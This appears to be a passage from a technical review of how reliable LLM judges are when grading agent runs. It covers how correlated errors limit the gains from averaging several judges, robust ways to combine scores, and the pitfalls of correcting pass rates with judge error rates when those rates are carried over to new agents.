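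### Averaging several judges

When k judges grade the same run, the error of their average depends on how often they make the same mistakes. If every judge's error has the same variance and any two errors have a correlation of r, the average keeps this share of one judge's variance:

r + (1 − r)/k

Only the second part shrinks as the developer adds judges. Apollo Research measured correlations of up to 0.78 between the errors of Claude models, though mistakes in its reference labels may have inflated them. Here is that value beside a much lower one:

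| Number of judges | Variance left, r = 0.3 | Variance left, r = 0.78 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| 9 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| Unlimited | 0.30 | 0.78 |

The typical size of an error is the square root of the variance, so averaging three judges reduces it by 27% in the first case and by only 8% in the second. The formula covers only the part of the error that varies from run to run. If every judge scores a point too high on average, their mean is also a point too high, however many judges there are. This helps explain why averaging brought only modest gains in Apollo Research's study.

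The reciprocal of the formula, k / (1 + (k − 1)r), gives the number of independent judges that a panel is worth. Kohli's nine-model panel, whose errors had an average correlation of 0.39, was worth 2.2, and adding similar models could not raise that above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Weighting the votes by accuracy, or estimating each judge's error pattern, recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared mistakes.

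Different kinds of models can still make correlated errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared language models with two systems built only to return decisions on text answers, and found that the two groups' errors correlated. One reason may be that the rubric left some conventions unstated.

Errors are even more strongly correlated across repeated calls to one model. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated votes by Qwen3 models on pairs of text answers, and 0.66 to 0.71 for a MiniMax model. At a correlation of 0.95, averaging eight calls would leave 96% of a single call's error variance.

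Lail and Markham nevertheless raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 71.7% to 81.5% by averaging eight scores per chatbot answer. Most of the gain came from the first three calls. Their test counted a tie for the best answer as a mistake, and averaging cut ties from 20.4% to 4.5%, so much of the improvement probably came from separating answers that had received the same whole-number score. Separating ties is useful for picking the best of several runs, but wouldn't necessarily help with judging runs against a fixed pass mark.

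The formula also assumes that the judges are equally good. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, trained a program to predict which of ten judges would be reliable on each summary or search-based answer, and averaged only those judges' scores. Agreement with people peaked at around five to eight judges, then declined slightly as less reliable ones were added.

Unreadable output from one judge can distort a combined grade more than a weak judge's scores do. If two judges give a run 7 and 8, and a program reads the third judge's unreadable output as 0, the mean is 5 but the median is 7. In *RoPoLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) found that the smallest of 13 judges gave unreadable output on 33% of prompts in one multilingual test of chatbot answers. They recommend a version of the median that handles several scores at once. When the errors are ordinary noise, the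 mean is more precise, so a developer who can detect unreadable output could drop it and average the remaining scores.

Averaging over runs has a similar limit. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), Qwen 3.8 27B and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 2,070 agent runs from 1 to 5. Their scores correlated at 0.89 for individual runs and 0.98 when averaged for each agent set-up. Averaging cancelled out much of the disagreement over single runs, but Gemini's scores were still 0.13 points lower on average. Neither correlation measures whether the two judges agreed with people.

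### Whether the errors carry over to new agents

All four methods assume that the judge makes the same errors on new agents as on the labelled runs, and they become unreliable if it doesn't. A plain average needs no labels, but a developer who chooses or weights the judges by their past errors makes the same assumption.

The web-agent results from Lù and colleagues allow a rough test of the correction. Across all agents, their GPT-4o judge had a sensitivity of 0.83 and a specificity of 0.87. Correcting with these rates lowers the judge's estimate of the Qwen agent's success rate from 31.7% to about 27%, closer to the experts' 22.3%. But it lowers the estimate for the Llama agent from 17.5% to about 6%, much further from the experts' 17.0%. The correction made the Llama estimate worse because the judge over-credited that agent much less than the others.

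A correction that uses the same error rates for every agent can't fix a wrong ranking either, because the corrected rate always rises with the observed one. On WebArena, the Qwen agent would stay ahead of the GPT-4o agent, although the experts ranked the GPT-4o agent higher. The correction also divides the difference between two agents by J, which makes a false difference look larger.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found exactly this with answers to biology questions. Two judges graded Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and both judged Qwen's answers much more accurately. These are the estimates of Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's:

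| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.048 | +0.048 |
| Raw grades | −0.127 | −0.115 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −0.330 | −0.218 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.002 | −0.066 |
| PPI++ with separate labels | +0.149 | +0.137 |

With shared error rates, the intervals excluded zero, so the report would have presented a wrong result as statistically significant. With separate error rates, the intervals ran from about −0.6 to at least +0.3, too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction of the difference right but overstated its size about threefold. When a judge is this poor, PPI++ relies mostly on the human labels, so an unlucky sample of labelled questions could explain the overstatement under both judges.

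Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, with confidence intervals. But a difference that matters may go undetected in a small labelled sample. On mathematics questions, the intervals for the difference in J included zero under both judges, yet the shared correction still produced a clear gap between two models of almost equal accuracy. If a developer had 20 labelled failures from each of two agents and a judge with a specificity of about 0.30, the difference in specificity would have a margin of error of about 28 percentage points.

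Robot judges have the same problem, since RoboJev's fitted probabilities were much less accurate in unfamiliar laboratories.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a judge's error rates on one agent can't in general be applied to another, because they can depend on the runs themselves. Its protocol corrects a pass rate only if the judge is informative and the labelled runs cover the kind of run being judged. Otherwise, it reports a range of possible rates. People keep labelling a random sample of new runs to detect changes in the judge's errors. Agents that the data can't separate share a range of ranks. The protocol has not yet been used on real agent evaluations with live judges. The first planned test will check whether a judge's errors change with run length.
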